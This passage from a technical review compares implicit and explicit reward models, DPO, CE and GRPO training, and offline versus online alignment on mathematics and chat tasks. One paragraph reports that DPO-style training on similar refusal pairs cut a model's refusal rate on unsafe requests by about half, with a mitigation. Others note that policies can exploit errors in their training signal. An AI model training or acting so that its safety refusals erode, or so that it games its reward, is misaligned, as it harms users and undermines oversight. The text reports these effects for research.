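The proof uses no labels or loss, so the identity holds for any two autoregressive models, as long as the reference model gives nonzero probability to everything the policy can write. If the policy were a model fine-tuned on recipes, q_t would measure how recipe-like the text was likely to become. The proposition guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the model's own response scores, but whether either kind of score tracks correctness depends on training.

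q_t is an exponential average of the reward, which gives far more weight to high rewards than an ordinary average does, although Yuan and colleagues call it an exact expectation. Suppose that after some prefix, 1% of the reference model's continuations have a reward of 2.2 and the rest have a reward of −2.2. The ordinary average is −2.16. At β = 0.05, the exponential average is 1.97, which the sigmoid converts to a predicted success probability of 0.88, even if only that 1% of continuations are correct.

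Their Proposition 3.2 states that q_t lies between the ordinary average of the rewards and their maximum. These bounds resemble Math-Shepherd's two ways of labelling a step, by the share of completions that succeed or by whether any succeeds. Yuan and colleagues argue that the share is too low when the model writing the completions is weak and that the second label is too high, so a value in between could be more accurate. However, the bounds are computed from the model's own rewards and are wrong if those rewards are wrong, whereas Math-Shepherd's labels come from checked answers.

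There is an ideal case in which the running sum does track the chance of success. Suppose the policy writes only correct solutions, in the same proportions as the reference model does. Let p_t be the reference model's chance of reaching a correct answer from the first t tokens, and p_0 its chance at the start. Then

q_t = β log( p_t / p_0 )

A step that lowers the chance of success from 60% to 6% gets a reward of −0.05 × log 10, or −0.115, and a harmless step gets zero. The policy that produces these rewards has the lowest CE loss when every response the reference model could write is labeled without error, for the reason given in the earlier example with 80% good responses.

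Even in this case, q_t measures progress relative to the starting chance of success. It is zero before the first token on every prompt, so σ(q_0) is 0.5 for both an easy problem and a nearly impossible one. Real training sets are also far from the ideal. With eight solutions per problem, the policy can fit the labels by spreading the reward over the tokens in many ways, including putting most of it on wording that happens to correlate with correct answers.

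### Choosing the best of several solutions

Yuan and colleagues tested the step rewards by using them to choose solutions. They computed the rewards with versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had trained on its own solutions to the mathematics problems described in the previous section. Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct generated the candidate solutions to the 500 problems in MATH-500. Each solution's score was its lowest step reward.

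The table gives the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct, averaged over N = 4, 16 and 64. Each column heading names the model that wrote the solutions. The untrained judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before this training, and it scores steps by its own log-probability with no reference model.

| Judge | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one solution) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
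| Untrained Llama 8B | 16.5 | 50.5 | 70.5 | 45.8 |
| DPO | 23.9 | 55.5 | 71.7 | 50.4 |
| NCA | 23.5 | 53.7 | 71.2 | 49.4 |
| CE | 23.6 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 48.4 |
| KTO | 17.5 | 50.7 | 68.9 | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, re-implemented | 22.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 | 47.8 |

Choosing among solutions with any of the judges is much more accurate than taking a single solution, but the untrained model already provides most of the gain when used as a judge. Training with CE adds 2.6 points to its average and training with DPO adds 4.6, while KTO adds nothing. On the 70B model's solutions, the CE judge does worse than the untrained one, and its accuracy falls from 70.6% with four candidates to 67.2% with 64. With more candidates, there are more wrong solutions that a judge might overrate.

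The CE judge leads Math-Shepherd by only 0.6 points, which is too small to mean much on 500 problems. But Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times as much computation for data collection and training, a figure Yuan and colleagues repeat in the ICML 2025 version. The CE judge needs less computation because it uses whole-response labels. An explicit reward model can use those labels too, but none was trained on the same data in this experiment.

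On their own, the CE and KTO judges did worse than majority voting, which picks the most common final answer without a reward model. A further test combined the judges with majority voting by adding up the scores of solutions with the same answer and picking the answer with the highest total. CE did best of the four losses in this test. One explanation is that its errors are fairly independent between solutions, so many of them cancel out when the scores are added.

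Yuan and colleagues also tried a second stage of training on step labels from Math-Shepherd, but it brought no improvement. They caution that the labels are noisy and that their way of training on them may not have been the best. Although the DPO and CE models were good at judging solutions, they became worse at solving problems themselves, as the next section describes.

### Dropping the reference model

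Scoring the solutions with both models took about twice as long as generating them when Mistral 7B generated them, and about a fifth as long when the 70B model did.

Yuan and colleagues removed the reference model from the DPO judge during training, during scoring, or both, and average accuracy stayed near 50%. They suggest that the reference model, which had already been through preference training, gives high probability to good steps, so subtracting its log-probability removes useful information. A good step that is likely under both models can then get a lower reward than a bad step that is unlikely under both.

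They also argue that dropping the reference model is equivalent to using a uniform one, whose constant log-probability cancels in any comparison. This holds only between steps of equal length, because a uniform model's log-probability is constant per token, so its total depends on the length of the step. The result is useful to anyone who wants a judge that takes less compute, but it suggests that the ratio is less essential to the judge's success than the theory implies. The test did not include the CE loss.

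### Comparison with explicit reward models

By 2024, several groups, including Lin and colleagues, had reported that implicit rewards generalise worse than explicit ones, especially on unfamiliar data. To explain why, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters), using the same pairs, the same Bradley–Terry loss and three random seeds. For the implicit models, this loss is the DPO loss. The researchers measured how often each model gave the better response in a pair the higher reward, so guessing scores 50%.

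| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Another set of mathematics pairs | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

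The fifth row has the most worrying result for a mathematics judge. The implicit models learned RewardMATH almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on mathematics pairs from another benchmark, RewardBench. The explicit models did not have this problem. In the third row, however, implicit models trained on chat judged mathematics and code better than explicit ones. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for that advantage.

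For the failures, they blame reliance on particular tokens. Their analysis holds the network's hidden states fixed and trains only the final layer. A training step on a pair then changes the explicit reward of some other response by an amount proportional to

⟨ h, h⁺ − h⁻ ⟩

where h is the hidden state for that other response, and h⁺ and h⁻ are those for the better and worse responses in the pair. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so a paraphrase of the better response usually gains reward as well.

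Training on one response changes the implicit reward of another by a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. Each term is the inner product of two hidden states times a coefficient. For a token in the better response, the coefficient is positive when the two tokens are identical and often negative when they are different words that could fill the same place. For example, if training makes "yes" more likely at the start of an answer, "sure" can become less likely there, because the two compete for probability. The reward of an answer that begins with "sure" may then fall, even though it means the same as one that begins with "yes".

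In one experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, much worse than guessing.

They also prove that, for one-token responses with fixed hidden states, an implicit reward model trained on pairs is exactly 50% accurate on tokens it never saw in training. The loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, so the softmax's normalising term cancels and each update changes only the output weights of the two training tokens. Any two unseen tokens therefore keep equal rewards.

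This proof does not apply to the CE loss, because the normalising term remains when the loss scores one response. An update on a good response lowers the output weights of all other tokens in proportion to their probability in that context. Unseen tokens then get different rewards, but the differences depend on how likely the tokens were, not directly on their meaning. The CE loss probably has the same weakness, although none of these experiments used it.

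An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, which is evidence against another possible explanation for the gap, that it has to learn both. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, because they are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct cycles from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for the explicit model, but generated no correct cycles. This is possible because a ratio can rank responses well even when both of the models it compares give every correct response a negligible probability.

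The gap also appears outside chat and mathematics, as in the *AgentRM* tests described earlier. Best-of-N tests may hide it when the solutions resemble the training data in style, as the Llama 8B model's solutions did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

### Training on every prefix

The CE loss fits the total reward of a finished response, but a process reward uses parts of that total. Gao and colleagues argue that this mismatch makes the step scores unreliable. A total of 2.2 gives the same loss whether the reward comes from a decisive step in the algebra or from a heading at the top of the solution.

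Their alternative, the implicit prefix-value reward model, keeps the log-ratio but applies the label after every token. It divides the running sum by the number of tokens so far:

v_t = (β/t) Σ_{i≤t} log( π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i) / π_ref(y_i | x, y_<i) )

For a response of T tokens with label l, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ_t [ l log σ(v_t − m) + (1 − l) log(1 − σ(v_t + m)) ]

where m is a margin, set to 5 in the experiments with β = 10. Every prefix of a correct solution gets a good label, including a prefix that contains an error which the solution later corrects. This is less odd than it looks. If many solutions pass through the same prefix, the average of their labels is the chance of success from that point. In practice few solutions share a long prefix, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. The margin and the balancing of the data also mean that σ(v_t) is no longer a calibrated probability,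 as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiments compared this model with DPO and CE judges, using four language models. For each problem, the fine-tuned language model wrote five solutions, and the judges trained on one correct and one incorrect solution. Best-of-N accuracy in the table is averaged over two problem sets, MATH-500 and Minerva-Math. ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the wrong step in a solution, and its F1 score penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The explicit judge is Q-RM, which scores individual tokens.

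| Language model | Test | DPO | CE | Prefix-value | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Best-of-N | 26.3 | 25.1 | 28.1 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | ProcessBench | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Best-of-N | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | ProcessBench | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Best-of-N | 7.7 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ProcessBench | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
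| Llama 3.2 3B | Best-of-N | 19.9 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ProcessBench | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

The CE judge is about as good as the others at choosing whole solutions, and the implicit judges are nearly tied for Qwen3 8B. It is much worse at finding errors. On ProcessBench, which tests this, the prefix-value model beats it by 13.7 points with the smallest Qwen model and by 3.4 points with the largest. Part of the difficulty is that ProcessBench solutions are formatted differently from the training solutions, so the scores also depend on how well a judge handles the change in style. The prefix-value model also mostly does better on a third set of problems, AMC-23, but that set is too small to show which judge is better.

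The margin accounts for less than half of the improvement on ProcessBench. With m = 0, the prefix-value model based on Qwen3 0.6B still scored 37.0, compared with 25.4 for the CE judge. In best-of-N, removing the margin lowered the model's accuracy from 28.1% to 26.1%, slightly below DPO. Giving more weight to late prefixes made the model better at choosing whole solutions, while giving more weight to early ones made it better at finding errors.

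It is less clear that matching training to use explains the gain. On ProcessBench, the researchers scored each step by the log-ratio of its own tokens because this worked better than the running sum from the start of the solution (39.1 against 32.1 for the prefix-value model). Yet that model's training loss uses an average over the whole prefix, never the score of a single step. The ablations also don't show how much of the gain comes from dividing by length, which the CE judge did not do.

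The change in the running sum is an awkward measure of progress for this model. If v_t stays at 5 throughout a solution, the estimated prospects never change, but the running sum still rises by 5 with every token, so every token appears to help. Gao and colleagues state that the change in the sum should not be read as a difference in the probability of success.

Their own check supports the warning. They stopped solutions at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens, and had the language model finish each branch once. The absolute prefix value predicted whether the finished solution was correct with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The change in value from the added token had a correlation of only 0.02 with correctness. A strong correlation was unlikely, since one token rarely decides a solution and each branch had only one completion, but scores for single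 tokens evidently carry very little information about the final answer.

### Using the step scores in reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues tested whether a weak step score can still help training when added to a reliable outcome reward. They ran GRPO with a rule that checks the final answer, added advantages computed from each judge, and averaged accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems. With Qwen3 0.6B, GRPO with the rule alone reached 14.5%. Adding the CE judge lowered accuracy to 13.3% and the DPO judge lowered it to 14.0%, while the prefix-value model raised it to 16.3%. With Qwen3 8B, the prefix-value model raised accuracy from 33.5% to 36.3%. Its gains on the two Llama models were 0.5 and 0.1 points.

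They also extended the updates to tokens that the policy had not sampled. A language model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary at once, so the ratio can score alternative tokens without generating more text. Their method, DistRL, updates every token with a probability of at least 0.1. On average, only 1.33 tokens per position meet this condition, so DistRL adds few alternatives. With the prefix-value model, it raised accuracy by another 0.4 points on Qwen3 0.6B and 1.4 points on Qwen3 8B. With the CE judge on the smaller model, accuracy rose from 13.3% to 14.7%, about the same as GRPO with the rule alone. These results have no error bars, so the smallest differences could be noise.

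The judge has to keep learning during such a run, because the policy's solutions change. In a test with Llama 3.2 1B, simple updates on the new solutions lowered the judge's accuracy towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen judge. Gao and colleagues prevented this with a separate offset for each prompt, based on the share of its sampled solutions that were correct. When 80% are correct, they add log 4, or 1.39, to the score inside the sigmoid, which is equivalent to subtracting the −1.39 offset derived earlier for the CE loss. They also gave more weight to whichever label was rarer on that prompt. Either change alone kept the judge stable, and using both worked best. On Qwen3 0.6B, the two together raised the policy's accuracy from 15.4% to 16.7%.

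## Does offline training on the ratio produce a policy as good as PPO or GRPO?

Offline training on the ratio usually produces a weaker policy than online training. The difference seems to come more from training on old responses than from the choice of loss.

Yuan and colleagues report an extreme case. They had their trained judges, which are still language models, solve the 500 problems in MATH-500 themselves. The table shows the results beside each model's average accuracy as a judge, from the previous section.

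| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Problems solved (%) | Accuracy as a judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| DPO | 25.8 | 50.4 |
| CE | 28.6 | 48.4 |
| NCA | 35.6 | 49.4 |
| KTO | 46.6 | 45.7 |

The standard error is again about two points, so KTO's gain could be due to chance, but the large drops under DPO and CE could not. KTO generally gives responses smaller weights than the CE loss does, so its model may have changed less. That would explain why it judges poorly but kept its ability to solve problems.

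Judging uses the probabilities of responses that already exist, but to write a solution the policy has to avoid a bad token at every position. Suppose training moves 0.2% of the policy's probability at each position to tokens that derail a solution. The log-probability of a sound 300-token solution falls by only 0.6, which lowers its reward by 0.03 at β = 0.05. But about 45% of the policy's new solutions contain at least one such token. If each one ruined the answer, a policy that was 45% accurate before would fall to about 25%.

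Yuan and colleagues' results show that a model can judge well but solve problems poorly. They don't show that offline training has to make a model worse at solving problems, because the researchers built these models to judge. A developer who wanted a model to solve problems would choose β, the learning rate and the stopping point by how many problems it solved. The experiment also included no PPO or GRPO model trained on the same problems.

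Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a better result in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with offline DPO on its own solutions to mathematics problems, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 47.4% to 53.7%. Offline DPO can therefore raise or lower the same model's accuracy on the same test. The two experiments used different training problems and settings, and no one has determined which difference caused the opposite results.

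### Where the lost probability goes

DPO's loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely, and other responses then gain the probability that the pair loses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses during training. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

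Earlier work, including *From r to Q*, attributed the effect partly to fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO. Razin and colleagues found that it also occurs without that stage. They trained three models, each on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the gain went to variants such as "yes", so the drop was benign. IPO produced similar results.

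The cause lies in how a language model computes token probabilities. Each token v has an output vector W_v, and its score before the softmax, called a logit, is the inner product of W_v with the hidden state h. The softmax's normalising term cancels in DPO's gap:

log π("No") − log π("Never") = ⟨ W_No − W_Never, h ⟩

If the output vectors stay fixed, a gradient step moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never. The logit of any other token v then changes in proportion to ⟨ W_v, W_No − W_Never ⟩. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes most of it, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

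Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for disagreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (2, 0), "Never" at (2.5, 2) and "Yes" at (−2, 0). If h moves by the difference between "No" and "Never", which is (−0.5, −2), the logit of "No" falls by 1, that of "Never" falls by 5.25 and that of "Yes" rises by 1. If these are the only tokens and their probabilities were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become 0.53, 0.0004 and 0.46. At β = 1, the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.01, but the policy is now far more likely to give the opposite answer, "Yes".

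For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states over the tokens of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = ⟨ H⁺, H⁻ ⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

The CHES score is higher when the network's internal representations of the two responses are more similar, and pairs with high scores contribute most to displacement. Such pairs can occur in safety training, where both responses may be refusals. When the researchers used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the fall, and worked better than adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses.

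Correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematics problem often share most of their steps, so they may also be prone to displacement. But Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial fall in the log-probabilities of the preferred solutions in their online and semi-online DPO runs on mathematics, and adding a fine-tuning loss on those solutions brought no benefit.

### Does the CE loss avoid displacement?

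The CE loss on a good response falls only if that response's own reward rises, so plain CE should resist displacement better than DPO. The first step can still make a good response less likely, because the two losses begin with the same gradient on a pair, but they respond differently afterwards. In the example with "No" and "Never", the first step left "No" with a reward of −0.46 and "Never" with −4.71. The table gives the next weights for β = 1.

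| Loss | Upward weight on "No" | Downward weight on "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| CE without offset | 0.61 | 0.009 |
| CE with midpoint offset | 0.11 | 0.11 |

DPO has almost stopped updating, and "No" is less likely than it was before training. Plain CE now puts almost no weight on "Never" and makes "No" more likely, which reverses that drop. The midpoint offset removes this correction because it makes the two weights equal again, so the update continues to favour "Yes". The reward shift that made CE perform as well as DPO in Jung and colleagues' experiments could therefore also bring back DPO's weakness.

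This calculation gives a reason to expect less displacement from plain CE, but it is not an experiment. Razin and colleagues' analysis covers losses on pairs. The closest test, by Yuan and colleagues, is discouraging. CE lowered the Llama model's solving accuracy by 16.6 points, nearly as much as DPO did. NCA, which pulls the better response's reward towards a positive target, lowered it by 9.6 points. That fits the idea that supporting good responses helps, although the CE loss supports them too.

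The policy's outputs can get worse even if every good response in the training set becomes more likely, because some of the probability those responses gain may come from correct solutions outside the training set.

### Responses missing from the data

In reinforcement learning, coverage is how well a dataset represents the responses a policy might produce. A fixed dataset can cover the reference model's usual responses but none of those a new policy starts to produce.

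A loss on pairs can reach its minimum while nearly all of the probability moves to a response outside the data, as in the earlier example with three responses. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a version of this example in which the first response always beats the second and the reference model never writes the third. DPO can give the third response a probability of 0.9, but PPO can't, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

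This example relies on an extreme preference, in which nobody ever chooses the second response. *The Importance of Online Data* shows that a DPO policy can fail without that assumption, even if the implicit reward is nearly correct for every response that the reference model can write, including the constant that DPO normally leaves undetermined. If each of these rewards is too low by a small amount e, each response has only exp(−e/β) times the probability it should have, and the rest can go to a response that the reference model never writes. With e = 0.05, about 5% of the probability is lost when β = 1, and 63% when β = 0.05.

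The example also applies to the CE loss, because it assumes an accurate reward for each individual response, which is the best CE could achieve. A small β makes the problem worse because a small error in the reward then corresponds to a large error in the log-ratio.

Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty is never infinite. The paper's guarantee for DPO then has the form

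shortfall ≤ constant × C √ε

where the shortfall is measured in the KL-penalised objective, ε is the average squared error of the reward on the reference model's responses, and C is the largest value that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) could take for any policy and response. A response with a log-probability of −90 under the reference model makes C at least e^90, so the guarantee is useless in practice. That doesn't prove DPO will do badly, only that low error on the data gives no assurance that it will do well.

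The corresponding guarantee for RLHF needs to consider only policies close to the reference model. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty. The penalty β KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ) therefore cannot exceed the largest possible gain in reward, which gives

KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ) ≤ 2R/β

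An online algorithm can enforce this limit because it computes the penalty on the policy's own responses. If the policy starts producing text that the reference model almost never writes, the next samples are likely to contain that text, and the penalty lowers its probability. But the limit is loose when β is small. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, it allows a divergence of 40 nats. *The Importance of Online Data* shows that RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's, but this doesn't establish how large the difference is in practice.

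To test the role of the penalty, the paper introduces hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh responses, which need no labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate of a model with 2.8 billion parameters from 44.4% to 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, and reduced its divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49 nats. With 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, though this gain is less certain given the spread between three seeds. HyPO's win rate was still lower than PPO's in earlier work, so the penalty probably accounts for only part of PPO's advantage.

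Moving probability to responses outside the data can also be useful. In another of the paper's examples, three responses have the feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), the policy's logits are linear in these features, and each response starts with a probability of one third. Suppose the data contain only the first two responses and people prefer the second. Moving the weights by the second response's features minus the first's changes the probabilities to 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51. Both responses in the data become less likely. The policy has generalised correctly if the third response is the best, but the update is harmful if that response is bad, and we can't tell which is true from the training pairs alone.

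Some published weaknesses of DPO do not explain PPO's advantage. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) divide prompts into those where the reference model is already ideal and those where it is poor. They prove that, under mild conditions, DPO, IPO and related losses cannot improve the policy on the second group without making it less than ideal on the first. Training can almost always reduce these losses further by moving the policy away from the reference model, even on prompts where that model is already ideal. But the RL objective has the same property, since its optimum is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β) on every prompt where the rewards differ.

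### Why fresh responses help

It is not obvious that online training should help when the reward model is trained on the same comparisons DPO would use. The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do, and the policy's new responses add none until somebody judges them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with *The Importance of Online Data*, examines this puzzle.

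They first prove that fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on it gives the same policy as DPO, provided that the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the log-ratio and both stages find their optimum. Fitting the reward model to the comparisons then gives r = β log(π̂/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt, where π̂ is the policy that DPO would have found. Since every policy is the optimum for its own scaled log-ratio, reinforcement learning on this reward returns π̂. Likewise, running PPO with the CE model's ratio as the only reward, and with the same reference model and β, would ideally return the CE model.

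Online training often does better in practice, so at least one of the ideal conditions must fail. Swamy and colleagues tested possible reasons for the gap by training Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss both online and offline so that differences between PPO and DPO could not confound the results. They report evidence against three explanations for the whole gap: a stronger pull towards the reference model, easier optimisation on fresh samples, and the wider range of data that a reward model can use.

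Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation–verification gap, meaning that a good response is easier to recognise than to write. The Hamiltonian cycles in the previous section are an example. A limited set of comparisons may be enough to teach a model a simple check but far too small to teach it directly how to write responses that pass. Reinforcement learning can then restrict its search to policies that do well on the check. They present this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. If it is right, fresh responses should help less on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing one.

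When a rule can check the answers, online training adds information because each new solution gets a new, correct label. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) expect online training to have a clear advantage when the true reward is available, but consider it an open question whether it has one when both methods depend on the same comparisons.

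### The same loss with old and new responses

Early comparisons of offline DPO with PPO changed both the loss and the source of the responses, so they cannot show on their own how much of a difference comes from the loss. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found that PPO performed better, according to *The Importance of Online Data*. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also compared offline DPO with online PPO, over a wide range of datasets and evaluations, and examined how the reward model and the training prompts affect PPO.

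Tang and colleagues separated the two causes by using IPO's squared-error loss for both kinds of training. The offline version used a fixed set of responses, and the online version sampled two responses from the current policy and used a learned preference model to pick the better one. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They used a separate "golden" preference model instead of human judges to measure how often each policy's responses beat a fixed baseline's.

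The researchers compared policies with the same KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that moves further has had more opportunity to improve or to exploit errors in its training signal. For both the online and offline versions, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence increased. The online version generally won more often at a given divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four tasks, with the largest differences in summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning is unlikely to explain this, since the offline results pooled many settings and the online results used only one.

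Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- **Coverage.** The online policy sees a wider range of responses, but this alone did not convincingly explain the gap.
- **Quality of the responses.** Offline training might suffer because an imperfect model wrote its data, but differences in quality did not convincingly explain the gap either.
- **The form of the loss.** The gap also appeared with losses that do not compare two responses.
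- **Model size.** Larger policies did not remove the gap.

Generating the responses in the fixed data with a model close to the policy's starting point did reliably help. This makes offline training resemble the first stage of online training. Yuan and colleagues' training solutions already came from the starting model, so their result can't be explained by the use of responses from a different model.

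The offline policies were better than the online ones at picking the preferred response in a pair, but they wrote worse responses. Across the experiments, a policy's accuracy as a classifier had little relation to the quality of its writing. Yuan and colleagues found the same split between judging and solving in a different setting and with a different loss.

A theoretical result suggests why judging may be easier to learn. For offline training on comparisons, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) compares learning a reward that ranks the best response first with learning the whole optimal policy, which gives every response the right probability. If the best response always leads by a clear margin, a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε) is enough to bring the expected loss from choosing the top-ranked response below ε. The existing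 guarantee for the whole policy requires a number proportional to 1/ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 100.

Kang's proof also assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the model can represent the true reward. The proof explains why a policy might perform worse than the judge trained on the same data, but not why training would make a solver worse than it was at the start, as DPO and CE did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

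### DPO compared with GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues varied both the loss and how often they updated the model that generated the responses. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Offline DPO used responses from the starting model throughout. Online DPO and GRPO sampled from the current policy before every update, and semi-online DPO copied the current policy into the generator once every 5, 10 or 100 updates.

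For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and DPO paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. For chat, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and DPO paired the best with the worst. Each result in the table comes from a model trained only on that type of task. The MATH-500 and NuminaMath columns show the percentage of problems solved. In the chat tests, a language model compares responses with those of a baseline, which is GPT-4 for the AlpacaEval column and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.

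| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
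| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On MATH-500, moving from offline to online DPO, which trains on fresh responses, adds 5.0 points. Replacing online DPO with GRPO changes the result by 0.6, within the standard errors of about 1.2 points. In chat, moving to online DPO adds 29.9 points on AlpacaEval and 12.2 on Arena-Hard, while switching from online DPO to GRPO lowers AlpacaEval by 7.9 and raises Arena-Hard by 3.9. On all four tests, using fresh responses therefore matters more than the choice between DPO and GRPO, and neither loss is consistently better.

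On MATH-500, offline DPO gains 6.3 points, over half of the 11.3 that online DPO gains. In mathematics, generating new responses every 100 updates also worked about as well as generating them at every update. In chat, training with the same interval was too unstable with the researchers' settings. The chat runs had only 1,000 prompts and went through all of them in 32 updates, so the policy would have trained on the same responses about three times before each refresh.

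The comparison of old and new responses is partly confounded, because some DPO runs also replaced the reference model whenever they refreshed the generator. This keeps the log-ratio small, since it measures only the change since the last refresh, and allows the policy to move further from its starting point. Without these replacements, online DPO's solutions to mathematics problems sometimes became extremely short and less accurate. The GRPO runs made only one update on each batch, so they do not test reusing a batch, which PPO's clipping allows.

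The researchers also had DPO compare every correct solution with every incorrect one, which made little difference to the results. Adding GRPO's loss to this version of DPO also made little difference. With fresh responses, the details of the loss seem to matter little in these mathematics runs. However, the runs did not include CE, which differs from DPO by fixing the level of each reward, and none of these changes tests the effect of that difference. A later section covers how CE behaves on fresh responses.

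A model might also become worse at mathematics because the reward doesn't measure mathematical skill. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3%. Training on fresh responses evidently doesn't prevent such a loss, so large losses are not confined to offline training. The missing reward for mathematics can't be the whole explanation for Yuan and colleagues' results, however, since their data consisted of mathematics.

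A second comparison is somewhat more favourable to GRPO. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to write out their reasoning before answering ordinary chat prompts, and scored the answers with a reward model. They tried DPO, PPO and GRPO and got the best overall results with GRPO. Writing out the reasoning helped with all three methods. With GRPO, the instruction-tuned Llama model's average score on three chat tests rose from 19.4 to 44.0 when it reasoned first, and from 18.5 to 35.8 when it answered directly.

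The DPO runs in this study used pairs sampled from the policy instead of from a static dataset. GRPO's lead is therefore evidence about the losses and their settings, but only weak evidence about standard offline training. Both studies used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results could differ for larger models.

### What offline training saves

Offline training takes less compute and is easier to run. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* rates DPO as more efficient than PPO in computation, speed and engineering effort. Offline DPO needs no value model, reward model or system for generating responses during training, and a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once in advance.

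Developers can also reuse a fixed dataset for many experiments. Yuan and colleagues trained models with four different losses on one collection of solutions. Developers can also try several values of β on the same responses without generating or grading new ones. In online training, each run has to generate and grade its own responses because they need to come from the policy being trained.

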